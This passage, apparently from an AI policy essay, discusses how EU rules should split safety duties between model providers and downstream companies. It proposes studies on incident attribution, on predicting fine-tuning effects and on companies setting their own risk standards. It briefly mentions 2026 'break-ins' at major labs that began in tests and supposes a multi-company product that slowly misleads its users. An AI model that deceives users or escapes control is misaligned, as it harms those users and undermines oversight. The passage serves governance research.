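The case for provider duties depends partly on how much systemic risk comes from the model itself rather than from how others use it. The break-ins of 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all began in tests, before any downstream company was involved, which supports a focus on providers. But they were also relatively easy to trace. If a product with components from five companies slowly misleads its users, perhaps nobody will connect the harm to the model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that research has documented the relationships between companies in AI supply chains rather poorly. The AI Office could improve the evidence by publishing how many serious incidents arose from the model, from components that others added, or from how people used the product. It would also need reports from downstream companies, since providers see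 only some of the failures.

It is also unclear whether providers lack information because others withhold it or because nobody could have predicted the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that commercial confidentiality is the main reason information is not shared along the chain. If so, better contracts could solve much of the problem, and the duties could stay with the provider. But Pacchiardi and colleagues question how well the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted, and contracts cannot help a provider foresee unpredictable effects. Researchers could test this by describing planned modifications to a provider, asking it to predict their effects, and comparing its predictions with the results. If providers predicted poorly, the case for giving modifiers their own duty to test would be stronger.

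The incentive example raises the question of whether downstream companies would take more care if the law required it. The high-risk rules will offer a rough test from December 2027, when they start to apply to recruitment but not to many other business uses. Researchers could compare agents that screen job applicants with similar agents that screen sales enquiries. If the recruitment agents gained many more human checks, that would suggest legal duties work. If both kinds gained similar numbers of checks, pressure from customers or the fear of lawsuits might be enough. The comparison would be imperfect because employers already have other reasons to be careful about discrimination.

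The dispute over companies shaping their own standards is easier to investigate because the AI Office already has the evidence. It receives every signatory's full criteria for acceptable risk and can compare them with each other and with independent test results. Without revealing trade secrets, it could publish how often it has asked a company to tighten its criteria. If that number were still zero after several years of new models, the Office would have to explain why every company's own standard had been good enough.
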